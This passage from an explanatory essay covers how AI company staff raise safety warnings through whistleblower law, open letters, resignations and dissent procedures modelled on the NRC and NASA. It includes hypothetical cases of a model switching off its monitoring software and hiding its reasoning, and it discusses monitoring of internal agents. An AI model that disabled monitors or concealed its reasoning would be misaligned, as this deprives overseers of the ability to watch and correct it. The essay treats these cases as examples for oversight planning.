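AI companies have legitimate secrets, such as the designs of their models, and a document that contains evidence of a danger may also contain those secrets. An employee who is right about the risk can still break a confidentiality agreement by sending the document to the wrong person.

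Under SB 53, a frontier developer can't enforce a contract that prevents covered employees from making a protected report. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety groups, and it may not cover a warning about something legal. The European directive also protects people who need to reveal a trade secret to report a breach.

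Employees are safest when they disclose only what the recipient needs. An employee might describe a test, give the result and say where the company keeps the logs, so an investigator can demand them later. The employee doesn't need to include the model's design or training code.

An employee should see a lawyer before copying documents, contacting anyone outside the company or signing a severance agreement. They should also call one if the company asks to search their personal phone or invites them to an investigative interview. The lawyer should be independent of the company and, ideally, have experience with both whistleblower and trade-secret cases. Deadlines after a dismissal may be short. A Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, for example, must reach the US Labor Department within 180 days.

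## Collective letters, refusals and resignations

Legal protection helps one employee at a time, and a court may take years to decide a case. Employees who are hard to replace have another source of power, because the company needs them to build its models. They can use it by signing a letter together, refusing a task or leaving.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Leaders also listen more carefully to someone who might leave, so an employee who would never quit is easy to ignore.

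Departures can weaken the pressure on an organisation to improve, though. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which served its customers badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest. The lost revenue mattered little because the government covered the railway's losses. An AI company whose most worried safety researchers leave could end up in a similar position.

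Hirschman also saw that people can't escape a public harm by leaving. A researcher who leaves an AI company still has to live with whatever its models do. People in this position may stay too long, because they can always tell themselves that things would be worse without them. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's government. Johnson reportedly greeted one of them with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Colleagues came to treat these officials as the official doubters, whose objections they expected and didn't have to answer.

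### Who is hard to replace

Curi reports that very few people can advance the most capable AI models, and that companies have offered the best of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They also get favourable vesting schedules and a lot of freedom to argue in public. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these people.

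The employees who know most about a danger may not have the most bargaining power. If five safety testers refuse to test a model, the company may be able to launch it with less testing, whereas it would have a serious problem that week if five engineers who run its largest training runs refused to start the next one. Testers who want leverage therefore need allies among the people who build the models.

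Staff can also use collective pressure against oversight, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 to bring back a chief executive the board had dismissed.

| Route | People needed | Cost to each person | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public letter | Usually hundreds or more | Low if many sign, higher for the first few | Google gave up a military contract |
| Refusing a task | A few who are hard to replace | Possible dismissal | Google postponed a security feature |
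| Threatening to leave together | Most of the staff, or a whole key team | Low if nearly everyone joins in | OpenAI rehired Sam Altman |
| Resigning and explaining why | One | Salary, unvested shares and access to information | OpenAI dropped its lifelong non-disparagement agreements |

Refusing to do a task is legally risky in the United States. Labour law protects most employees who act together over their own working conditions, but it may not protect a refusal based on a product's danger to the public, and it doesn't cover supervisors.

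### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The following April, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". More than 4,000 eventually signed, or about one in twenty employees. Google answered that its software was for non-offensive uses and only flagged images for people to review. About a dozen employees resigned.

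Staff also lacked information about the contract. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had told them it was worth only $9 million, but internal emails later obtained by journalists showed that colleagues expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year. In another email, a senior scientist advised colleagues discussing publicity for the contract to avoid "at ALL COSTS" any mention of AI.

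On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Google had expected the work to grow and gave it up within two months of the letter becoming public, which is strong evidence that the protest caused the change. The protest's effect on the Pentagon is much less clear, since Palantir, a data-analysis company, reportedly took over the work. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles.

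Also in 2018, a much smaller group of nine respected Google engineers got a feature postponed by refusing to build it, according to Bloomberg. The feature was an "air gap", which would physically separate sensitive data from other customers' data. Google needed it to compete for some military contracts.

### The Right to Warn

The Right to Warn letter of 4 June 2024 had only 13 signatories, all of whom had worked at frontier AI companies, and seven gave their names, according to the South China Morning Post. Everyone who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, TechRepublic reports. They asked the companies to do four things:

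- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support open criticism, as long as people protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline.

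The companies have partly met the first three demands. OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements before the letter, so the letter did not cause that change. Several companies have since improved their reporting channels, and California now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for some staff, but the letter was only one of several pressures on companies and lawmakers. OpenAI has made no progress on the fourth demand and still treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

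Critics thought the letter said too little about the danger. A writer for *The Open Letter*, published by CASMI, a Northwestern University centre, had expected details of the risks and was disappointed to read about legal agreements instead. Platformer noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The criticism of the letter is a little unfair, because the signatories were complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details, but readers still had no way to judge how serious the hidden risks were.

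Juliette Powell, who studies employee protests, told TechRepublic that such letters "don't amount to much without the support of the public". She thought op-eds, pressure on boards and withholding investment might work better. The Maven protest is a counterexample, but its signatories wanted one employer to give up one contract, and thousands of them used their own names.

### Pacing the Frontier

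More than two years later, AI company staff could sign a warning, *Pacing the Frontier*, alongside their bosses. The signatories on its website include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The warning had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The programmer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324 a few days later. Former OpenAI staff counted 394 signatories from OpenAI.

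The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing the automation of AI research. They didn't ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to check that every company complied, but didn't want a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

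So many senior people probably signed because the request was modest. An executive could support it without giving up anything immediately, whereas the Maven letter would have cost Google money. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. An engineer who worries about the pace of AI research can now point to hundreds of colleagues, and perhaps to the chief executive, who have said something similar under their own names.

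OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also paused some frontier work that summer, but Axios attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed a week before the letter. In September OpenAI signed a safety accord with President Trump, but the accord is voluntary and isn't the international system that the signatories requested. The letter clearly showed what staff believed, but there is only weak evidence that it changed what companies or governments did.

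### Staff and OpenAI's politics

Employees can also influence a company without a formal letter. Researchers and other staff told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation and the candidates who supported it to working with lawmakers in several states. The company backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a pro-AI political group he had already helped to fund, after some researchers openly criticised it. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that the group had raised more than $125 million from Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others.

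OpenAI attributes its positions to how fast its technology is advancing. Curi's sources also offered a more political explanation, that companies now expect some regulation and want to shape it in their favour. The staff who claimed credit have a reason to exaggerate their influence, and the company has a reason to play it down. Brockman's reversal is the best evidence for the staff's account, because he gave up a plan they had specifically attacked. But the evidence that they caused the reversal is moderate at best, since outsiders don't know what else he was considering.

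This influence has annoyed some people in Washington. Policymakers complained to Curi that AI companies switch between opposing and supporting proposals. A source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. Curi reports that researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

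The complaint has some substance, because a government can't rely on a promise that a company's staff might refuse to carry out. An agreement to slow down would have the same problem if the researchers who build the models opposed it. But the source may simply have preferred OpenAI's earlier positions. A company could avoid some of these reversals by consulting its researchers before it makes a promise.

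### People who resigned

According to Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its models became more powerful. His refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement helped make the agreement public, and OpenAI withdrew it within weeks. This is the clearest case of a resignation changing an AI company's behaviour. It helped that reporters could check the complaint against a document, and that OpenAI could fix the problem without delaying a product. Kokotajlo also had to risk losing his shares, which many employees wouldn't do.

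Other safety staff left OpenAI that year. Jan Leike, who with Ilya Sutskever had led its research on controlling superintelligent AI, left in May, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune named eight more people who had gone by August. They didn't all leave in protest; Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on alignment research at Anthropic.

Several more people left AI companies in one week in February 2026 for quite different reasons, but Tech Brew's *One exit after another* presents their departures as a sign of a wider ethical problem.

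| Person | Company | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, safety researcher | Anthropic | "Interconnected crises" in the world and pressure to set aside what matters most |
| Zoë Hitzig, research scientist | OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, co-founders | xAI | None critical of the company (Elon Musk suggested that he had pushed them out) |

Sharma's letter drew a lot of attention because he wrote that "the world is in peril". But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that he didn't explain exactly why he was leaving. Anthropic therefore had no specific charge to answer. Hitzig's warning was more useful. She argued in the New York Times that advertising would give OpenAI a strong incentive to break its own rules on how it treats users. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and not let them affect ChatGPT's answers, and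 outsiders can check whether it keeps that promise. Axios noted that most people at these companies remained confident they could manage the technology.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI that autumn after three and a half years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear, and wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

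Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that his colleagues "try to make good choices". He instead blamed a culture in which the company rushes from one launch to the next. His explanation resembles Vaughan's account of NASA, where conscientious people gradually accepted more danger.

OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It had paused some work after the Hugging Face break-in, but pausing after an accident is an example of the approach Robinson criticised. A better answer would have been an example of a launch that OpenAI delayed because its staff hadn't finished their checks, even though nothing had gone wrong.

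Some of Robinson's online critics wanted anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). That would be useful, since someone already rich gives up less by leaving. But people who stay also have shares, which give them a reason to keep quiet.

### The argument over staying

On 8 October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked people who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, argued that safety work inside them isn't slowing a dangerous race, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warned about motivated reasoning, saying that he had played down the risks of AI for years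 because he wanted to continue the work he loved.

Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders don't have. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and told readers that it needs people like them. That doesn't make him wrong, but a researcher should compare their current job with a particular job elsewhere, which could be at LawZero or another organization. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team for METR, and wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

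Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave reasons for staying in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagined a company whose leaders won't accept much delay or expense for safety, but where about ten employees take the danger seriously. They can't stop a launch, but they may be able to introduce cheap safeguards that don't inconvenience their colleagues, such as better monitoring of the company's own AI agents. If they leave, possibly nobody else will do this work.

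The Hugging Face break-in seems to conflict with Shlegeris's argument, which implies that a few insiders should be able to get safeguards such as monitoring. OpenAI's executives had reportedly put speed ahead of two employees' warnings about weak monitoring. After the break-in, OpenAI tightened its rules for pausing dangerous activity, so insiders may achieve the most just after an accident, if they have a plan ready.

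Anthropic's history complicates Bengio's advice. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Anthropic has produced a lot of safety research and published one of the first safety frameworks, but it also became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Leike and other safety researchers later left OpenAI for Anthropic too. People who leave one frontier company for another may make the new one more careful without slowing the AI race.

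People who leave can keep raising concerns from outside. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a judge to let them submit arguments against the company's plan to free its business from its nonprofit's control. Less than two weeks later, former employees joined outside experts in an open letter about the plan, Fortune reported. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. It said it made the decision after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had far more power over the plan than the former staff did.

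Whether to stay also depends on the person's work. Bengio's argument applies strongly to someone who mainly makes models more capable, because their work helps the race. If they are hard to replace, leaving also sets the company back. A safety researcher who leaves may slow the company very little and remove a check on it. But if that researcher's work only makes launches easier to justify, Bengio's argument may apply to them too.

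Some employees who stay avoid public criticism to keep their influence inside the company. That can be sensible for one person, but if they all do it, lawmakers may conclude that the experts aren't worried. An employee who stays should therefore be careful not to sound more confident in public than they are.

### The cases nobody sees

Counting famous cases can't settle this argument. Suppose 100 employees each try to get one safeguard adopted, and 40 succeed. The company is unlikely to announce that it nearly launched without those safeguards. If five of the 60 who failed resign and publish essays, outsiders will probably see those five failures and none of the 40 successes.

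The record of letters is biased in the opposite direction. Newspapers report a letter with 3,000 signatures, but rarely one that twelve people signed and their manager ignored. People who refuse a task may also settle the matter quietly or lose their jobs without anyone outside the company learning why. So the table above shows what each route can achieve, but not how often it works.

An independent group could get better evidence by interviewing former employees, including those who left quietly or on good terms. It could ask which safeguards each had requested, how the company responded and whether anyone else would have made the same request. Former employees may exaggerate their importance, so the group would also need to ask their colleagues.

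An employee can run a similar test on their own job. They could write down one safeguard they expect to achieve by staying, such as independent monitoring of every internal agent by 1 March, and what they will do if it isn't in place by then. They should leave out anything confidential and show the note to a friend outside the company. Otherwise, they may find a reason to extend the deadline when it arrives.

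## How leaders should handle warnings and test their own channels

An employee who gets a serious answer to a private warning has less reason to resign or write an open letter. The executive or director who receives the warning may not know whether it is right, and may be days away from a launch. Agreeing on a procedure beforehand helps, because someone improvising under pressure will be tempted to pick whatever suits the launch.

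### From the warning to the answer

In the invented board memo of 4 May, two testers reported that a new model had switched off its monitoring software in 31 of 200 tasks. The launch was ten days away. The chair of the safety committee should acknowledge the memo that day and say who will handle it and when the testers will get an answer. The chair shouldn't give an opinion yet, because a remark like "I'm sure this is fine" is hard to take back.

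The chair should protect the testers before discussing the memo with the executives it criticises. That means keeping a list of everyone who knows who wrote it, preserving the test logs, and telling their managers in writing not to change the testers' duties, access or pay without approval from outside the team. The outside approver can still allow changes unrelated to the memo, including dismissal.

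Someone who didn't build the model and won't earn a bonus for launching it should then investigate. They should first write a short summary of the testers' claim and ask the testers whether the summary is accurate, so they don't risk spending a week refuting a claim the testers never made.

The company has to decide whether to halt before the investigation is finished. The chair needs to ask which steps the company plans to take in the meantime that it couldn't undo later. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't undo harm the model has already done or recall a model that people have downloaded. If staff are already using the model in-house, postponing the launch does nothing about that more immediate risk. A sensible default is to hold any irreversible step until the testers have an answer, unless a named person signs a statement of the reason for going ahead.

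The answer should be in writing, especially if the company disagrees with the warning:

> An engineer from the security team repeated your test with the safeguards that customers will have. The model switched off its monitoring software in 3 of 200 tasks, compared with 31 in your test. We will launch on 21 May, a week late. From today, staff must not use the model without those safeguards. You think three failures are too many, but we disagree because a second system should catch them. We will withdraw the model if that system misses one. We have attached your memo and this reply to the launch decision. You can appeal to the full board by 18 May.

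The testers now know what would change the decision, and they can watch for it. Keeping the testers' own words beside the approval lets anyone who reads one see the other. It also gives directors evidence that they met their legal duty to respond.

### The nuclear regulator's process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear reactors, has a formal version of most of these steps. *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) explains how employees can challenge a position the agency has adopted. The employee normally talks to managers first, then files a form describing the objection, the likely consequences of ignoring it and an alternative. The employee also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. Employees who want to hide their identity can file through a manager.

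| Stage | Goal (business days) |
|---|---|
| Screen the report | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | 10 |
| Appoint a panel | 10 |
| Investigate and write the panel's report | 75 |
| Decide | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

If a report seems to involve an immediate danger to the public, managers are supposed to act on it without waiting for the panel.

The panel normally has three members, including one from a list the employee supplies. Its chair usually comes from another office and can never be the employee's boss or that boss's boss. The panel agrees on a summary of the issues with the employee before it investigates, and it should ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives. A senior manager then decides. The panel's advice isn't binding, but the manager has to explain the decision in writing.

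The employee has 15 business days to appeal to the NRC's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Whoever hears the appeal aims to answer within 77 business days and doesn't have to appoint a new panel. Meanwhile, the employee must still do any work that follows from the decision. The NRC keeps the file for 30 years, and staff must enclose it with any related document that goes to the commissioners.

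One weakness is that the person who decides normally runs the office that issued the disputed position. The process is also slow. Its goal of 135 business days is about six months, and a full appeal can take the total past ten months. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the agency has not always met even that goal, and that in March 2026 it set a new one of 11 to 21 business days. The agency plans to rank objections by safety importance, avoid investigating the same issue twice and free reviewers from their other work. Mike King, the executive director, said that many past objections were "not all that safety significant" and that reviews would remain thorough.

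There is little evidence for the faster process. The NRC had tried it only twice, both times on objections to drafts, and took an average of 7.5 business days. The reform also followed a law and a presidential order that pushed the agency to work faster, so it is worth watching whether, under the new ranking, the agency labels inconvenient objections as minor.

The most serious weakness is that people who use the process often think it has hurt them. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of employees who had formally objected. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. People may blame an objection for a bad review they would have received anyway. But the agency's inspector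 general found several employees whose ratings fell right after they objected, although it couldn't prove a connection. That finding appears in an internal study of reprisals, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

In 2015 about a third of all NRC staff believed that using these processes damaged a career, and about half didn't know whether it did. But the share who thought it was generally safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* points out that everyone who answered a 2016 survey of people who had filed these opinions reported a bad consequence. But the NRC blacked out the number of respondents, which may have been only one or two.

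### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck the left wing during launch, and managers had declined to get images of the shuttle in orbit that might have shown the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the managers' attitudes "clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic". It recommended an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers of them.

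With a separate technical authority, a manager who wants to waive a requirement, as the booster manager did before Challenger, has to persuade an engineer who isn't responsible for the budget or the launch date. The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told Congress he didn't want safety to depend on managers stepping in at the last moment once cost and schedule pressures returned, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

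NASA first built the technical authority as a separate network, then moved it into its existing engineering organisations after the first shuttle flight following the accident. The move put the decisions closer to people who knew the hardware, but it probably made their independence depend more on who paid and promoted them. NASA also created a centre for independent testing and analysis, so a worried engineer could get a second opinion from outside the programme.

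NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* defines a dissenting opinion as a disagreement that someone thinks higher management should review and specifically asks NASA to record. When there is time, the two sides write one document together, with the facts they agree on, both positions and their recommendations. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is also told. A dissenter who isn't satisfied can keep appealing, up to the head of NASA. Writing the document together is a good defence against structural secrecy, because a manager can't reduce the engineer's objection to one reassuring line.

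Somebody still has to ask for the dissent process, and nobody did at the end of the Challenger teleconference. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) shows that, 15 years after Columbia, the agency was still assessing whether the technical authority needed independent funding and how to improve the dissent process.

### Releasing a model every few weeks

A company that releases a model every six weeks would launch four before the NRC's old process produced its first decision. The new goal of deciding within two to four weeks would fit that schedule. The NRC's separate process for objections to a draft, which applies before the agency has settled its position, would also fit. An AI company could treat the approval of a launch as the draft and require a written answer to every formal objection before anyone signs the approval. It would need to do the same before starting a long training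 run or letting staff use a model widely, because some of the danger comes before the launch.

This rule would need a narrow exception. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, noted that managers could sign a disputed document before the evaluation was complete if they had a "compelling reason". At an AI company, managers could cite a competitor's launch as a compelling reason every month, so someone who doesn't run the product should have to approve each use of the exception.

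That person could be a technical authority like NASA's, who would have to consent before the company waived any requirement in its safety framework. The board should appoint them and set their budget. This would give them a stronger position than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. The chief executive could keep the final say, as the head of NASA does, but would have to explain every override to the board in writing.

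Reviewing objections quickly need not take much staff time. If ten objections a year each took two reviewers ten working days, the total would be 200 person-days, or roughly one full-time job. But the reviewers would have to drop their other work at short notice, which is hard in the week of a launch.

An AI company will face more pressure than the NRC or NASA to overrule an objection, often with weaker evidence on both sides. The NRC doesn't lose customers when it takes longer over a licence, and NASA flew the shuttle only a few times a year. Shuttle engineers could also compare a joint's temperature with those on past flights, but an AI company may have no comparable record for a new model.

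### What a false alarm costs

Leaders may fear that if they stop for one warning, they will have to stop for all of them. A calculation with illustrative figures can help. Suppose a warning has a 5% chance of being right, the harm would be $1 billion and a delay costs $10 million. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is right, *H* the harm, *C* the cost of the delay and *e* the share of the harm that the delay would prevent. The delay pays for itself if

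*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*,

which means that

*e* > *C* / (*pH*) = $10 million / (0.05 × $1 billion) = 0.2.

So the delay is worthwhile if it would prevent more than a fifth of the harm. If the company delayed for 20 such warnings, it would spend $200 million, and about 19 of the warnings would be false alarms. But if each delay prevented half the harm, the company would avoid $500 million of harm on average. If the warnings were independent, a company that ignored all 20 would have a 64% chance of ignoring at least one that was right.

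The answer changes if most of the harm falls on outsiders and the company counts only its own losses.

| Share of the harm that the company pays for | How effective the delay must be to pay for the company |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 100% |
| 10% | No delay would pay |

Suppose a delay costs the company $10 million and, if perfectly effective, prevents an average of $50 million in harm. For everyone together, the delay still has to be only 20% effective to cover its cost. But a company that bears 10% of the harm would save at most $5 million, so it would refuse even a perfectly effective delay. A director should therefore ask for the calculation both for the company alone and for everyone together. The second calculation should include outsiders' losses, since a delay can hurt them too. If customers missed out on $20 million of benefits while they waited, the total cost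 would be $30 million and the delay would have to be 60% effective.

A quick test can make false alarms much cheaper. Suppose a $1 million test, finished before the launch date, confirms 80% of true warnings and 10% of false ones. If a delay would prevent half the harm, delaying every time gives an average net benefit of $15 million per warning, while testing first and delaying only if the test confirms the warning gives about $17.7 million. But if a delay would prevent all the harm, always delaying is slightly better ($40 million against $37.7 million), because the test misses one true warning in five.

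The 5% is the least reliable number here. The people estimating it may want to launch, and the person who sent the warning may be too attached to that warning. Each side should write down its own estimate before they discuss it. If the product team says 1% and the tester says 20%, the delay must be 100% effective to be worthwhile by the first estimate but only 5% effective by the second, so the company should spend its time on that disagreement. If people could die, a dollar figure also leaves out a lot of what matters.

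### Testing the channel

A company can have a good procedure on paper that nobody uses. Five measures would help the board find out.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | Reports in a year, divided by staff and multiplied by 100, for each department | None from the people who test models |
| Time to answer | Median days to a written answer, and the share answered before the launch | Quick thanks, but answers after the launch |
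| Changed decisions | Share of reports that changed a launch, a safeguard or a public statement | None for several years |
| Reporters after a year | Their ratings, promotions and departures, compared with similar colleagues | They leave much more often |
| Planted test reports | Share that reach the right person with the evidence intact | Any that disappear |

Harrison concluded that the number of reports doesn't measure whether a process works, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. A fall might mean that managers are settling problems earlier or that staff have given up, and an anonymous survey can help show which. He also found that employees who filed objections mostly worried about whether the process worked, while the managers who decided on them mostly worried about how long it took. A company that measures only speed will therefore miss the employees' main concern.

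The share of reports that changed a decision is more useful, but it shouldn't be close to 100%, because that would suggest that people report only when they are certain. Someone outside the affected team should judge what counts as a change, or managers may count trivial ones, such as a corrected typo.

It can take several years to tell whether people who file reports are more likely to leave the company. Suppose 24 people file reports and six of them leave within a year, compared with 12% of similar colleagues. At that rate, about three of the 24 would normally leave, and six or more would leave by chance about 6% of the time. That should worry the board, but one year's figures aren't enough to be confident. The board should also ask why each person left. The company can't track anonymous reporters this way, but it can invite them to report back through the same channel.

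A director or outside auditor could test a channel by asking an employee to submit a realistic but invented finding, for example that a model hides its reasoning in 12 of 100 tasks. The director then checks how long the report takes to arrive, whether the summaries keep the number 12, and whether anybody tries to identify the sender. The report shouldn't accuse a real person, and the director should reveal the test before it delays a launch. Two or three tests a year are probably enough, since staff who suspect that every warning is a drill may ignore a real one. A single failure is much stronger evidence than a few passes, because a channel that loses half of all reports would still pass three tests in a row one time in eight.

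Companies will have few outside figures to compare their own results with. When Harrison looked at NASA, the US aviation regulator and the Food and Drug Administration, none of them measured the performance of its dissent process except through surveys. The Food and Drug Administration's survey results improved after it made dissenting opinions much more visible, which is a reason to tell staff how each case ended.

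### What companies have promised

OpenAI has adopted some of this. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it began to use safety cases to argue that its models are safe. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The review before staff use is the most important change, because OpenAI's earlier legal-compliance framework covered internal deployment only in some cases.

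The doubts are mostly about who writes the safety case. A team that wants to launch may write a persuasive one that leaves out the best objection. OpenAI could reduce this risk by asking someone outside the team to write the case against launching and keeping both documents together. It also lost some expertise when it dismissed Jasmine Wang, who helped lead this work, about a month earlier.

Trial testimony offers some evidence that OpenAI's board-level oversight can slow a launch. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises the company's restructuring, quotes Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee had often asked for more data. This suggests the committee does more than approve what executives send it, but the testimony doesn't show whether a staff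 warning prompted either delay request.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of the industry. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which includes xAI. The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed to some in December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

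| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Apply minimum standards of its own to those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

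The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. This oversight board could add some outside pressure if its members are independent and can see the audits.

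An auditor the company chooses and pays has a reason to go easy on it, and it isn't yet clear what standards the audits will follow. OpenAI has backed a California bill on standards for AI auditors, which might help. None of the five commitments covers warnings from staff. A board could make up for that by having the new auditor interview the safety testers without executives present, plant a few test reports, and send the results straight to the directors.
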